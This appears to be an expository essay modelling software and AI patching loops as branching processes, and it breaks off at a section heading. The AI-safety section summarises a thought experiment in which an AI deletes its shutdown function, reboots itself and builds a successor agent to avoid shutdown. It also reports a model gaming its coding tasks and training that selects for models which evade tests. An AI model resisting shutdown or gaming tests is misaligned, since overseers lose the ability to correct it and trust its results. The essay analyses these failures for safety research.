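# When Fixes Cause New Failures: Branching-Process Models and the Convergence Threshold

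## The claim that patching converges only below one new failure per fix

People improve software and AI models largely by finding failures and fixing them. Some fixes cause new failures, so whether the work ever ends depends on how many each fix causes. This can be modeled as a *branching process*, a probability model of a population in which each individual leaves a random number of offspring. Researchers have used such models to study the survival of surnames and the spread of neutrons in a reactor. If individuals leave fewer than one offspring on average, the population is certain to die out, but if they leave more than one, it can grow without limit. The claim about patching treats failures as the individuals. Fixing a failure removes it, and any new failures the fix introduces are its offspring.

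Suppose a team fixes all 100 known failures in a program, and each fix introduces 0.4 new failures on average (most introduce none, some introduce one or two). The team then has 40 failures to fix, then 16, then 6.4. After five rounds about one is left, and the whole job takes roughly 167 fixes. If each fix instead introduces 1.1 new failures on average, the 100 failures become 110, then 121, then 133. After ten rounds the team has made nearly 1,600 fixes and has about 259 failures left. In the first round or two, this growth would be hard to tell from bad luck.

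### What counts as a failure, and as a new one

A *failure* is a way a system goes wrong that would need its own fix. Ten reports of the same crash count as one failure, but a chatbot that leaks private data in response to two unrelated tricks has two failures if fixing one would leave the other. A *fault* is the defect in the code that causes a software failure. Many software studies count faults, which is not quite the same as counting failures. A *fix* is a change meant to remove a known failure, such as a code patch or a training update. The *patching loop* is the cycle of finding a failure, fixing it and searching again.

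The number of new failures per fix can be counted in two ways. The *introduction ratio* is the mean number of new failures introduced per failure fixed, whether or not anyone finds them. The *effective ratio* counts only those that someone later finds. The *convergence threshold* is an effective ratio of one, because only the failures that people find lead to further fixes.

Because the two ratios differ, the loop can converge and still leave the system worse than when the team started. Suppose each fix introduces 1.2 new failures and the team only ever finds half of them. The effective ratio is 0.6, so a loop that began with 100 known failures dies out after about 250 fixes. Those fixes also leave about 150 failures that nobody found. These belong to the *hidden stock*, the failures still present when the search stops finding any.

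Some cases need a ruling before anyone can count.

A fix may simply not work, or work only on the exact input in the bug report. The old failure then needs another fix, so it counts as one offspring of the failed attempt. A team whose fixes never break anything else, but fail 30 percent of the time, has a ratio of 0.3. This convention has precedents. Lewis (1964), in *Implications of a failure model for the use and maintenance of computers*, worked with a branching model of computer breakdowns in which a repair sometimes fails and the breakdown soon recurs. Shooman and Natarajan (1977), in *Effect of Manpower Deployment and Bug Generation on Software Error Models*, likewise counted an invalid correction as a "generated" error, whether it came from a typing mistake, a faulty analysis or a repair that worked only locally. (They also held that errors which people detect but leave uncorrected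 act much like generated ones. On the definitions above those are just backlog, since nobody has made a fix.)

A failure that existed before the fix and was only exposed by it does not count as a new failure. If a program crashes on opening, nobody can discover that its save function corrupts files until the crash is fixed. In *A model of large program development*, Belady and Lehman (1976) assumed that some errors cannot be detected until others are repaired. Exposing existing failures can make a patching loop much longer, but if the program started with a finite number of them, they eventually run out.

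More bug reports therefore don't necessarily mean more new failures per fix. *The Mythical Man-Month* (Brooks, 1975), a book of essays that grew out of managing IBM's OS/360 operating system, reports an observation by Betty Campbell of MIT. After a new release, the early bugs are found and fixed, few appear for several months, and then the bug rate climbs again. Campbell's explanation was that users had by then become skilled enough to exercise the new features fully, which exposed bugs that had been there since the release.

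Finally, new features add failures that no fix caused. Shooman and Natarajan therefore separated specification changes from corrections, and advised others to keep careful records so they could do the same. Without that separation, patching that would converge on its own can look as if it has stalled. For example, with an effective ratio of 0.4 and 30 failures added by new features each round, the backlog settles at 50, although the ratio is well below the threshold.

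### Brooks's estimate

Brooks wrote that fixing a defect has a 20 to 50 percent chance of introducing another, and described the process as two steps forward and one step back. He gave two reasons. First, a defect tends to appear as a local failure even when it has effects throughout the system. A repairer who makes the smallest change that fixes the visible problem will therefore miss the distant effects of that change, unless the program is very cleanly structured or very well documented. Second, the repairer is usually not the person who wrote the code, and is often a junior programmer or trainee. Brooks therefore advised rerunning nearly all the earlier test cases after every fix, though he admitted that this is very costly.

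Brooks's range of 20 to 50 percent is fairly reassuring if each bad fix adds one defect. Even at 50 percent, each fix adds an average of 0.5 defects, so 100 defects become 50, then 25, then 12.5. To reach the threshold of one new defect per fix, bad fixes would have to add two defects each at the 50 percent rate, or five each at 20 percent. Brooks gave no data for his range, and he did not say how often a bad fix adds several defects or whether he was including fixes that simply failed to work. The range is therefore an experienced manager's estimate of a probability, and any ratio calculated from it depends on an assumed number of defects per bad fix.

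Brooks also thought the ratio rises over time. On the same page he reported Lehman and Belady's study of successive releases of a large operating system, in which less and less of the effort went into fixing original design flaws and more and more into fixing flaws that earlier fixes had introduced. Each repair damages the program's structure a little, which makes the next repair riskier. Eventually, in his words, the fixing "ceases to gain any ground", with a step back for every step forward, which is a ratio of one. At that point, Brooks recommended a complete redesign.

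### The argument as applied to AI safety

In AI safety, the fix is often more training. In 2026 Anthropic described a nearly automatic version of the loop. Each AI agent, built on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8, works on one alignment failure, a way in which a model departs from what its developers intend. The agent searches the literature, proposes a training method, trains the target model for about half an hour on a single chip, and repeats these steps to try to raise the model's scores on safety benchmarks. The researchers reject any method that significantly degrades the model's general capabilities, and test the best one on a held-out benchmark and in open-ended audits. The best methods significantly reduced the failures they targeted in all ten cases.

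The argument that such a loop might not end well has four premises:

1. People find failures by searching for them, and they fix only what they find.
2. Fixes have side effects, and some of those are new failures.
3. A new failure may do more harm than the old one, or be harder to find.
4. The search may adapt, using the results of earlier fixes to choose where to look next.

The patching loop therefore dies out only if the effective ratio of new failures to fixes stays below one. Even then, the remaining failures may be worse than the ones the fixes removed.

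Premises 1 and 2 are enough to derive the threshold, but not to determine whether a project is above or below it. Fixes have side effects whether the ratio of new failures to fixes is 0.05 or 1.5. Premise 3 makes a count of failures a poor guide to harm, so one also needs *severity weights*, which measure how much harm one kind of failure does relative to another. It also lowers the *detection probability*, the chance that a given search finds a given failure, where one would want it to be high. Under premise 4, which describes *adaptive search*, a ratio measured in early rounds may not hold in later ones.

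Security patches can have side effects that tests miss. The survey *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) describes how an AI-written patch can compile and pass its unit test while introducing a new security weakness, "trading one vulnerability for another". The survey is applying to patches a 2023 finding about AI-generated code in general, so it shows that such trades are plausible but doesn't give their rate. It also cites work from 2024 in which repeated dialogue with a model cycled through variations of the same flawed reasoning instead of converging on a correct answer. In the terms above, that is a run of incomplete fixes with a ratio of one.

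Arbital's *Patch resistance*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the case closest to a claim about the ratio of new failures to fixes. In its example, programmers give an AI a shutdown function, and the AI deletes it because it can achieve its goals better while running. The programmers add a penalty for deleting or blocking the function, so the AI writes a new one that reboots it after shutdown. They then penalise running after shutdown, and the AI builds a separate agent to carry on its work while it is off. The system being repaired does some of the adapting in this example. The entry's general point is that when a patch blocks one course of action, the next-best course is likely to be very similar.

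The ratio in this story is one under either of two ways of counting. If each evasion is a failure, every patch introduces a new one; if the failure is the AI's tendency to avoid shutdown, every patch is an incomplete fix that leaves it in place. Someone could object that all the evasions were available from the start and each patch merely exposed the next, which makes the introduction ratio zero and the starting stock very large. Whether the loop ends then depends on whether the evasions run out, and the entry gives reasons to doubt that they do so quickly. However, the story is a thought experiment written to show a ratio of one, not to estimate how often real fixes behave like this. Arbital adds that a patch-resistant problem may be solvable, but resists simple solutions.

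### Whether the loop stops, and what it leaves behind

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) makes the optimistic case. It proposes that developers audit a model in many largely independent ways during training, look for the cause of any warning sign, rewind the training as far as necessary and try again. Its hypothesis is that this is "fairly likely to converge, after a reasonably small number of iterations", and that a model that comes through the process is very likely to be aligned. Convergence here requires an effective ratio below one. However, no value of that ratio can establish that the surviving model is aligned, because alignment depends on the hidden stock.

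A team that rewinds to an earlier stage of training discards the side effects of the later stages along with the failure, so its fixes need not pile up as code patches do. However, the essay's example from real model development is an incomplete fix. There were signs that Claude 3.7 was gaming its coding tasks, and adjustments to training only partly mitigated the problem.

The essay argues that every pass through the loop selects to some degree for models that evade the tests. An excellent and varied set of tests might remain useful for thousands of passes, but an unlucky developer with only two or three tests could be in trouble after a handful. For systems that reason far better than people, the essay is less confident that the loop would terminate, or that termination would mean the model was safe.

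Critics of iterative fixing mostly expect it to leave the serious problems unsolved rather than to loop endlessly. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* argues against relying on iteration to make an AI reliably corrigible, meaning willing to let people correct it, because iteration will fix the detectable problems quickly and then stop making progress. It gives the example of a shipbuilder who can test only on a lake but must promise a ship that will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Leaks and drag show up on the lake and are easy to fix, but most of the difficulty lies in problems that lake tests cannot reveal. It argues that AI training is worse in this respect, because training against a bad behaviour removes the behaviour without revealing whether its cause is gone. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* similarly argues that people can probably fix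 the problems they can see and iterate on, so the catastrophic cases are mostly those where the iterative loop breaks down.

So the optimists and these critics could agree that the effective ratio is, for example, 0.3 and still disagree about whether to deploy the model, because they dispute the stock of hidden failures. The threshold can only be used to predict whether the patching will stop, but anyone planning the work needs to know that too.

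### Where the mathematics comes from

No published work appears to model the whole argument, covering search, side effects and adaptation, as a branching process. The AI safety writings contain the premises but no equations. On the software side, *Closed source versus open source in a model of software bug dynamics* models how users and programmers report bugs and how the number of bugs in each part of a program changes, but not as a branching process. Lewis does use a branching process, but only for repairs that fail.

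The nearest precedent is Belady and Lehman's "fault penetration" model, which is in effect a family tree of faults. In each interval, the team removes some of the faults in every class and injects new ones in the process, so each class splits into the faults left over and the faults newly generated. After a few intervals, the tree includes faults generated while removing faults that were themselves generated while removing an original design fault. If the team generates as many faults as it removes, the total stays constant, but the number of classes keeps doubling. Belady and Lehman took that number as a measure of complexity, so in their model a system at the threshold gets harder to maintain even though its fault count doesn't change. The model is deterministic, so it gives no probability that the tree dies out.

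Shooman and Natarajan wrote down the threshold itself. Let *n* be the number of errors remaining, *r* the rate at which the team corrects them, and α the number of errors generated per correction. Then

d*n*/d*t* = α*r* − *r* = (α − 1)*r*

and the stock of errors shrinks when α is below one and grows when α is above it. This too is an equation for averages. They had little data to test their models on, since hardly anyone recorded rates of error generation. They did ask experienced software managers, who confirmed that on rare occasions debugging does go out of control, and that the organisation then either scraps and rewrites the program or brings in a new team of "Super Debuggers". If those managers were right, ratios above one did occur in the software of the 1970s, but they were unusual.

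## Working out what a given ratio implies

Shooman and Natarajan's equation gives only the average course of a patching loop. A branching process also gives the chance that the loop ends and how far the amount of work can vary from the average. The simplest kind is the *Galton–Watson process*. Francis Galton devised it in Victorian England to study why prominent families were dying out, and turned to the mathematician Henry William Watson when he could not solve it.

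### The process, round by round

*Criticality and self-organization in branching processes* (Corral and Font-Clos, 2012) sets out the steps for earthquakes, in which a slip in one section of a fault can set off slips in others. The same steps work for patching.

Round 0 consists of *N* known failures. The team fixes each of them, and each fix introduces a random number of new failures that someone later finds. These make up round 1, fixing them produces round 2, and so on. A fix introduces no new failures with probability *p*₀, one with probability *p*₁, two with probability *p*₂ and so on. This list of probabilities is the *offspring distribution*. Its mean,

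*m* = *p*₁ + 2*p*₂ + 3*p*₃ + …

is the effective ratio. The model assumes that every fix draws from the same distribution, independently of every other fix. (Real projects have several kinds of failure, and their ratios change over time. Later sections deal with both.) Each round is on average *m* times the size of the one before, so round *t* contains *Nm*ᵗ failures on average.

To find the chance that the loop ends, it helps to pack the offspring distribution into a single function, the *generating function*:

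*f*(*x*) = *p*₀ + *p*₁*x* + *p*₂*x*² + …

A *chain* is one failure together with all the failures descended from it. Let *q*ₜ be the chance that a chain has ended by round *t*, with *q*₀ = 0. If the first fix introduces two failures, the chain has ended by round *t* only if both of their chains end within *t* − 1 rounds, which has probability *q*ₜ₋₁ squared. Three failures would give the cube, and so on. Averaging over the number of offspring gives

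*q*ₜ = *f*(*q*ₜ₋₁)

so anyone with the offspring distribution can work out the chance of ending by applying *f* over and over, starting from zero.

Suppose 70 percent of fixes introduce no new failures, 20 percent introduce one and 10 percent introduce two. Then *m* is 0.4, and the chance that a chain has ended is 0.7 after one round, 0.889 after two, 0.957 after three and 0.983 after four, and it keeps rising towards one. If the shares are instead 30, 30 and 40 percent, *m* is 1.1. The chance is then 0.3 after one round, 0.43 after two and 0.50 after three, but it never exceeds 0.75, so one failure in four starts a chain that never ends.

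The slope of *f* explains the difference. Between zero and one, the graph of *f* rises and never bends downwards, and it reaches the point (1, 1) with slope *m*. If *m* is at most one, the graph stays above the diagonal line *f*(*x*) = *x* until it meets it at 1, so the repeated steps climb to 1. If *m* is above one, the graph reaches (1, 1) from below the diagonal, so it must have crossed the diagonal earlier, and the steps stop at that crossing. *Stochastic individual-bases models* (2026), a mathematical text on population models, gives the general rule that the extinction probability is the smallest non-negative solution of *f*(*x*) = *x*. Watson noticed that 1 is always a solution and wrongly concluded that every family eventually dies out. According to Corral and Font-Clos, Irénée-Jules Bienaymé had known the correct theorem 30 years earlier.

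The one exception is when every fix introduces exactly one new failure. Then *m* equals one and *f*(*x*) is *x*, so the chance of having ended stays at zero and the loop runs forever. Arbital's shutdown story is an example of this case, which textbooks set aside as trivial, because each patch in the story led to exactly one new evasion.

With any randomness, a loop with a ratio of exactly one eventually ends, even though the average number of failures stays at *N* in every round. By a late round, most loops have ended, but the few still running have grown large enough to keep the average at *N*. Corral and Font-Clos also show that, whatever the ratio, the number of failures eventually either falls to zero or grows without limit. So if a project's count of open failures has stayed level for a long time, something outside this simple model is probably holding it there, such as a steady supply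 of failures from new features.

### The total number of fixes

A team that starts with *N* failures makes *N* fixes in round 0, *Nm* on average in round 1, *Nm*² in round 2 and so on. For *m* below one, these add up to

*N*(1 + *m* + *m*² + …) = *N*/(1 − *m*)

If one failure leads to *T* fixes on average, then *T* is the first fix plus *T* more for each of the *m* failures it introduces. So *T* = 1 + *mT*, which gives *T* = 1/(1 − *m*).

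For a project with 100 known failures:

| Effective ratio *m* | Average total fixes | Rounds until about one failure is left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 111 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 167 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 10,000 | 458 |

Halving the gap between *m* and one doubles the work, so raising *m* from 0.9 to 0.95 adds 1,000 fixes, while raising it from 0.1 to 0.15 adds about seven. The ratio is also the average share of the work that goes into repairing earlier fixes, which at 0.9 is nine fixes out of ten.

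Peter Williams (2009), in the blog post *Software Project Convergence*, built a spreadsheet model of a project that shows the same effect with more familiar quantities. Each week the developers fix as many bugs as they can, up to a limit, while a separate team tests the previous week's code. In one run the project starts with 1,000 bugs, a fix changes 100 lines of code on average, and each changed line introduces 0.007 bugs. The ratio is 100 × 0.007 = 0.7, and the formula gives about 3,300 fixes. Another run starts with 500 bugs but has 0.009 bugs per changed line, which makes the ratio 0.9 and the total 5,000 fixes. The second project starts with half as many bugs but needs 50 percent more fixes. The developers in both runs can fix at most 120 bugs a week, so on average the first project needs at least 28 weeks and the second at least 42.

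(Strictly, these are introduction ratios. They equal the effective ratios only if the testers eventually find every bug.)

Williams assumed his input figures, so they aren't evidence of real ratios, but they show that the size of a fix matters as much as the care taken over each line. At 0.009 bugs per line, a project crosses the threshold once its average fix exceeds 111 lines. If the same team cut its average fix to 50 lines, the ratio would be 0.45 and the 500 bugs would take about 900 fixes instead of 5,000. This assumes that bugs arise in proportion to lines changed and that small fixes work as well as large ones. Brooks's warning about repairers who make the smallest change that fixes the visible problem is a reason to doubt the second assumption.

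### How far one project can stray from the average

The total depends on luck as well as on *m*. To say how much, one has to choose an offspring distribution. The usual first choice is the Poisson distribution, which fits when a fix has many opportunities to break something and only a small chance of doing so at each. The total number of fixes that one failure leads to then follows the *Borel distribution*. The chance that it is exactly *n* is

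e^(−*mn*) (*mn*)^(*n*−1) / *n*!

Finner, Kern and Scheer (2014), in *On some compound distributions with Borel summands*, derive this for insurance, where one claim can set off further claims. The mean is 1/(1 − *m*), as before, and the variance is *m*/(1 − *m*)³.

At *m* = 0.9, one failure leads to 10 fixes on average, with a standard deviation of 30. About 41 percent of failures need a single fix, 56 percent need at most two, and only 17 percent need more than ten. A few very long chains account for most of the fixes. A developer who reviews a typical handful of bugs will therefore think the project is in much better shape than it is.

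The total number of fixes is easier to predict, relative to its average, when there are many initial failures, because the chains are independent and long ones partly offset short ones. For 100 failures at a ratio of 0.9, the average is 1,000 fixes and the standard deviation is 300, so 1,500 fixes would be unlucky but plausible. At 0.99, the average is 10,000 and the standard deviation is almost as large, which makes the average nearly useless for planning.

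The standard deviation of 30 also depends on the Poisson assumption. For an offspring distribution with variance σ², the variance of the total is σ²/(1 − *m*)³. With *m* still at 0.9, the standard deviation falls to about 9.5 if 90 percent of fixes introduce exactly one failure and the rest none. It rises to about 90 if 9 percent of fixes introduce ten failures each and the rest none. The average total is 10 in all three cases. A project whose fixes are usually clean but occasionally introduce many failures is thus much harder to predict than one with the same ratio whose fixes never introduce more than one.

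### Just below the threshold and just above it

Suppose one project has a ratio of 0.95 and another 1.05, and both start with 100 failures. After one round the first has 95 failures on average and the second 105, but chance typically moves either number by about 10. After five rounds the averages are 77 and 128, with standard deviations of 19 and 27, so a project below the threshold can still have about as many failures as one above it. The two don't clearly separate until about the tenth round, after roughly 800 fixes in the first project and 1,260 in the second.

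The number of fixes needed to show that a ratio is below one rises quickly as the ratio approaches one. With Poisson offspring, a ratio *m* measured over *F* fixes has a standard error of the square root of *m*/*F*. A true ratio of 0.9 is two standard errors below one after about 360 fixes, 0.95 after about 1,500, and 0.99 after nearly 40,000. A loop with 100 starting failures and a ratio of 0.99 takes only 10,000 fixes on average, so it would usually end before there was enough data to show that its ratio was below one.

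Blumberg, Worden and colleagues (2015) ran into this problem in *Assessing Measles Transmission in the United States*, when they modelled an outbreak that began at Disney theme parks in California in December 2014. Forty Californians caught measles there, and 91 more cases followed in the state. All 131 people could have passed the disease on, and 91 of them caught it from others in the group, which gives a ratio of 91/131, or 0.69, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.48 to 1.04. Although the estimate was well below one, 131 cases were not quite enough to rule out a ratio above one.

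The interval was that wide because a few people with measles infect a great many others, as a few bad fixes might each introduce many failures. Blumberg and colleagues allowed for this by using a more spread-out distribution than the Poisson. When they assumed far more extreme unevenness, the interval widened to between 0.34 and 1.71, but the estimate stayed the same. They also treated the first round separately. The 40 cases seemed to produce about 48, a ratio of 1.2, and the ratio afterwards was 0.47, though the difference could have been chance. A patching team with those numbers would have no good way to tell whether it had improved since its worrying first round or had only been unlucky in that round.

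Above the threshold, a loop may still end. With Poisson offspring and *m* = 1.1, the probability *q* that a chain started by one failure ends (the extinction probability) solves *q* = e^(−1.1(1 − *q*)), which gives *q* = 0.824. A single failure starts an endless chain with probability of about 0.18. The approximation that Corral and Font-Clos derive for ratios just above one, 2(*m* − 1)/σ², gives the same figure. Ten failures start at least one endless chain with probability 0.86. With 100 failures, the chance that every chain ends is 0.824^100, or about four in a billion. Calling a chain "endless" assumes that the system has unlimited room for new failures, which the next section discusses.

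For a given ratio, this risk is lower when the number of failures introduced varies more from fix to fix. If 11 percent of fixes introduce ten failures each and the rest introduce none, *m* is again 1.1, but a single failure starts an endless chain only about 2 percent of the time, since most chains stop at the first fix. With 100 failures, the chance of at least one endless chain is about 88 percent. People working on a small project of this kind would probably never learn that its ratio was above one.

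The chains that do end are also misleading, because they look as if they came from a lower ratio. *Supercritical general branching processes conditioned on extinction are subcritical* (2007) proves, for a wide class of processes, that a process with a ratio above one that happens to die out behaves just like a process with a ratio below one. The lower ratio is the slope of *f* at the extinction probability, which for Poisson offspring is *m* times that probability. This gives 1.1 × 0.824, or 0.91, for *m* = 1.1, and 0.41 for *m* = 2. The two ratios in each pair have the same value of *m*e^(−*m*), which *The scaling limit of the root component* (2023) gives as the definition of a "dual" pair.

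A team that calculates its ratio only from bugs whose whole chain is closed will get an answer below 1 even if the true ratio is 2. The team also has to count the chains that are still open.

### New features and limited capacity

So far the only new failures have come from fixes. Now suppose that new features bring in λ failures a week. In a steady state, the number of fixes a week, *L*, must cover the λ new arrivals plus the *mL* failures that the fixes themselves introduce. So *L* = λ + *mL*, and

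*L* = λ/(1 − *m*)

*Introductory Lectures on Stochastic Population Systems* (2017) gives the same formula for the average size of a population with immigration, provided *m* is below one. The backlog of 50 in the earlier example comes from this formula, with 30 failures a round divided by 0.6.

If the load exceeds the number of fixes the team can make in a week, the backlog grows even though the ratio is below one. For example, a team that can make 45 fixes a week and faces 12 new failures a week from features can handle the load at *m* = 0.7, which is 40 fixes a week. At *m* = 0.75 the load is 48. Working at full capacity, the team makes 45 fixes, which introduce 33.75 failures on average. Adding the 12 from features gives 45.75 new failures a week, so the backlog grows by 0.75 a week, or 39 a year, which is slow enough that it is easy to blame on a bad quarter.

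For a team with capacity *c*, the ratio has to stay below 1 − λ/*c*, which in this example is 0.73. *Customer sojourn time in GI/G/1 feedback queue* (2017) gives the equivalent condition for a queue that jobs sometimes have to rejoin, like a bug whose fix didn't work. In *Stabilization of Branching Queueing Networks*, Brázdil and Kiefer (2011) analyze networks in which a job can create several new jobs when it finishes. They show that such a network keeps returning to empty if the total inflow at each server, including jobs created by other jobs, can stay below that server's service rate.

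Even just inside the limit, many failures can be open at once. *Computing Customers Sojourn Times in Jackson Networks Distribution Functions and Moments* (2021) covers the simplest queue of this kind, in which jobs arrive at random, take a random time and return with a fixed probability. The average number of open jobs in such a queue is the load divided by the spare capacity. With a load of 40 and a capacity of 45, an average of 8 failures are open. If the ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.727, the load rises to 44, which leaves a spare capacity of 1 and an average of 44 open failures.

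Extra staff raise the capacity, so they help below the threshold. Above it, they make the backlog grow faster, because each fix adds *m* − 1 failures on average and a bigger team makes more fixes a week.

### Fixes that remove several failures, and percentages of bad fixes

Some fixes remove more than one failure. For example, a single change to how a program checks its input might cure three separate crashes. If a fix removes *k* failures on average and introduces *j*, the number of failures falls by an average of *k* − *j* per fix. The process then converges when *j* is less than *k*, and the expected number of fixes needed to clear *N* failures is *N*/(*k* − *j*). With *k* = 3 and *j* = 1.5, a team clears 100 failures in about 67 fixes, even though each fix introduces more than one new failure on average. The effective ratio is the number of new failures per failure removed, which is 0.5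 here and so below the threshold of 1.

This advantage may not last. A fix can remove three failures only if three share a cause, and such clusters are probably fixed early. If the remaining failures have separate causes, *k* falls to one, and fixes that introduce 1.5 failures each will make the backlog grow.

Masuda, Shanthikumar and Sumita (1984), in *A General Software Availability/Reliability Model*, built a model in which one repair can remove or introduce several errors. They noted that researchers had only recently begun to study the effect of such multiple changes, and that one model from the year before let the number of errors change by at most one per repair. They also capped the number of errors, reasoning that the owner would discard any system that exceeded the cap. In practice, a loop above the threshold is likely to end with the system being discarded.

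The possibility that a fix introduces several failures matters when the only figure available is a percentage of bad fixes, such as Brooks's 20 to 50 percent. That percentage is the chance that a fix introduces at least one failure, or *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ + …, whereas *m* is *p*₁ + 2*p*₂ + 3*p*₃ + …. A fix that introduces four failures is counted once in the percentage but four times in *m*. If each fix removes one failure, the percentage is a lower bound on *m*, and the two are equal only if no fix introduces more than one failure.

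The gap between the bad-fix rate and the ratio depends on how much the number of new failures varies from fix to fix. If that number follows a Poisson distribution, a bad-fix rate of 20 percent means a ratio of 0.22, 50 percent means 0.69, and 63 percent puts the ratio at the threshold of 1. With other distributions, the loop may never end even if 90 percent of fixes are clean, provided the other 10 percent introduce more than ten failures each on average.

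## Choosing a model when the ratio changes or the system is finite

The calculations so far assume that the ratio never changes and that a system has unlimited room for new failures. Neither is quite true of real software. Software engineers have models that relax one assumption or the other. Most are *reliability growth models*, equations for how many faults testers will have found by a given date. Managers fit them to test records to decide when to release a program. The early ones assumed that developers remove each fault at once and never introduce another. The models below allow for new faults in different ways.

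### A constant ratio, with dates

The usual starting point is the equation d*m*/d*t* = *b*(*a* − *m*). Here *m*(*t*) is the number of faults found by time *t* (no longer the ratio), *a* is the number present at the start, and *b* is the rate at which testers find each remaining fault. Ohba and Chou (1989), in *Does Imperfect Debugging Affect Software Reliability Growth?*, kept the assumption that developers always remove the fault they are working on, but let each fix add α new faults on average:

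d*m*/d*t* = *b*(*a* + α*m* − *m*)

The bracket is the number of faults remaining, which is the original *a* plus the α*m* introduced minus the *m* removed. Call it *u*. Each fault found changes *u* by α − 1, so d*u*/d*t* = −*b*(1 − α)*u*, and *u* = *a*e^(−*b*(1−α)*t*). Since *m* = (*a* − *u*)/(1 − α),

*m*(*t*) = *a*/(1 − α) × (1 − e^(−*b*(1−α)*t*))

When α is below one, the total approaches *a*/(1 − α), as it does in a branching process with a constant ratio. When α = 1, every fix replaces the fault it removes, so *u* stays at *a* and the number found grows linearly, *m* = *abt*. When α is above one, the number of faults found and the number remaining both grow exponentially.

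The equation also gives dates, which the round-by-round calculation did not. Suppose a program has 100 faults and testers find the remaining ones at a rate of 10 percent a week:

| New faults per fix, α | Total faults found | Weeks until one remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 46 |
| 0.14 | 116 | 54 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 92 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 461 |

Every fault in this model is eventually found, so the introduction ratio equals the effective ratio. If testing stops early, *u* is the stock of hidden faults.

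Fitting the curve to a project's test record can't determine α, because the curve depends only on *a*/(1 − α) and *b*(1 − α), and many different values of α can give the same pair. For example, a program with 100 initial faults, α = 0.5 and *b* = 0.1 produces exactly the same curve as one with 200 initial faults, α = 0 and *b* = 0.05. If the testers work at a steady pace, the curve does show which side of the threshold a project is on, since it flattens when α is below one and steepens when α is above one. Estimating α requires tracing which faults came from fixes.

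This affects how much weight to give two published figures. Huang, Kuo and Lyu (2007), in *An Assessment of Testing-Effort Dependent Software Reliability Growth Models*, report that about 14 percent of the faults removed in Ohba and Chou's study led to new ones. They also fitted their own version of the model to 19 weeks of test data from a database program, covering 328 faults, and estimated about one new fault per 100 removed. Their version uses testing effort instead of calendar time, but α is just as hard to separate from the other unknowns, so their estimate is weak evidence that the ratio was low.

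Kapur, Gupta and colleagues (2008), in *Effect of Introduction of Fault and Imperfect Debugging on Release Time*, describe an older model in which a fix works with probability *p* and otherwise leaves the fault in place. The expected number of failures found is (*a*/*p*)(1 − e^(−*bpt*)), which is Ohba and Chou's formula with α = 1 − *p*. This match is a good reason to count a failed fix as one new failure. It also means failed fixes alone can never push the ratio above one.

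### Births and deaths of faults

W. Kremer's *Birth and death bug counting* (1983) used a *birth–death process*, in which a count moves up or down by one at random moments. Suppose developers remove each remaining fault at rate μ, and each remaining fault leads to new ones at rate ν. A fault then lasts 1/μ on average, so the ratio, which is the average number of new faults it produces, is ν/μ. The average count shrinks if ν is less than μ.

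In a birth–death process above the threshold, the chains started by *N* faults all die out with probability (μ/ν)^*N*. At a ratio of 1.1, this probability is 0.91 for a single fault. It is 0.82 with Poisson offspring, which is lower because the number of offspring varies less than in the birth–death process.

Gokhale, Lyu and Trivedi (2006) used Kremer's model of individual fixes in *Incorporating Fault Debugging Activities Into Software Reliability Models*. A fix lowers the number of faults by one with probability *p*, leaves it unchanged with probability *q*, or raises it by one with probability *r*. They simulated a backlog of 34 faults and found that the program could get worse once *p* was low enough and *r* high enough. The average change in the number of faults per fix is *r* − *p*, so the threshold is *r* = *p*.

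The formula for total fixes needs the ratio *q* + 2*r*, which counts every attempt. Suppose *p* is 0.7, *q* is 0.2 and *r* is 0.1. The ratio is then 0.4, so clearing 100 faults takes 100/(1 − 0.4), or about 167 fixes. Of these, about 117 lower the count, 33 leave it unchanged and 17 raise it. Putting *r*/*p*, which is 0.14, into the same formula gives only the 117 fixes that lower the count. Either ratio can be used to decide whether the loop converges, because both cross one at the same point.

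*Mathematical modeling of software reliability testing with imperfect debugging* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2010) analyses the same three outcomes with and without an upper limit on the number of defects. If fixes remove defects more often than they introduce them, the expected results of the two versions converge as the limit increases. A high limit therefore makes little difference well below the threshold. Above the threshold, the limit prevents the number of defects from growing endlessly, but the program stays full of them.

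They also found that data on failures and remaining defects can never determine exactly how many defects a program started with. As testing continues, the variance of the estimate approaches a value above zero.

Most reliability growth models also treat repairs as instantaneous, although Kremer's model and the simulation both account for repair time. In one of Gokhale and colleagues' examples, testers have found about 23 faults and developers have fixed about 18 of them. The program then fails 1.5 times as often as it would if every known fault had been fixed immediately. That gap closes when the developers catch up, so it isn't evidence of a high ratio.

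### Faults that arrive with time, and faults of a second generation

Yamada, Tokuno and Osaki's two models tie new faults to the passage of time instead of to fixes. *Selecting Best Software Reliability Growth Models* (AL-Saati, 2020) lists both formulas. The total number of faults that have ever existed grows exponentially in one model, as *a*e^(α*t*), and linearly in the other, as *a*(1 + α*t*). Here α is a rate per week, not a number of faults per fix, so it makes no sense to compare it with the threshold of 1.

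In the straight-line model, the number of faults remaining settles at *a*α/*b*. With 100 initial faults, a weekly detection rate of 10 percent and α = 0.01, the program gains one fault a week and the backlog settles at 10. In the exponential model, the backlog eventually grows for any positive α. In both models, new faults keep arriving even if nobody fixes anything, so the models suit faults from new features or a changing environment better than side effects of fixes. Fitting either model to a patching loop could make a project with a ratio of 0.3 look as if it will never finish.

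Zeephongsekul, Xia and Kumar separated *primary* faults, which are there from the start, from *secondary* ones, which fixes introduce. The distinction matters if the two kinds have different ratios. Suppose fixing a primary fault introduces α₁ secondary faults, and fixing a secondary fault introduces α₂ more. The total number of fixes for *N* primary faults is then

*N*(1 + α₁/(1 − α₂))

provided α₂ is below one. Only α₂ decides whether the loop ends. With α₁ = 0.3 and α₂ = 1.05, 100 faults become 30, which looks excellent, but the next rounds bring 31.5, 33 and 35. A team should therefore measure the ratio separately for repairs of earlier repairs, even though it will have fewer of those to count.

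Researchers are still adding to this family of models. *A Testing-Effort Based SRGM Incorporating Imperfect Debugging and Change Point* (Samal, Kushwaha and Kumar, 2023) lets conditions change partway through testing. *Imperfect Debugging Software Reliability Model with Exponential and Linear Characteristics* (Liao, Chiang and Liao, 2025) combines exponential and linear terms in the number of faults. But models of imperfect fixing generally assume that the introduction rate per fault is constant or falls over time, whereas Brooks thought that it rises.

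### A ratio that rises as the code ages

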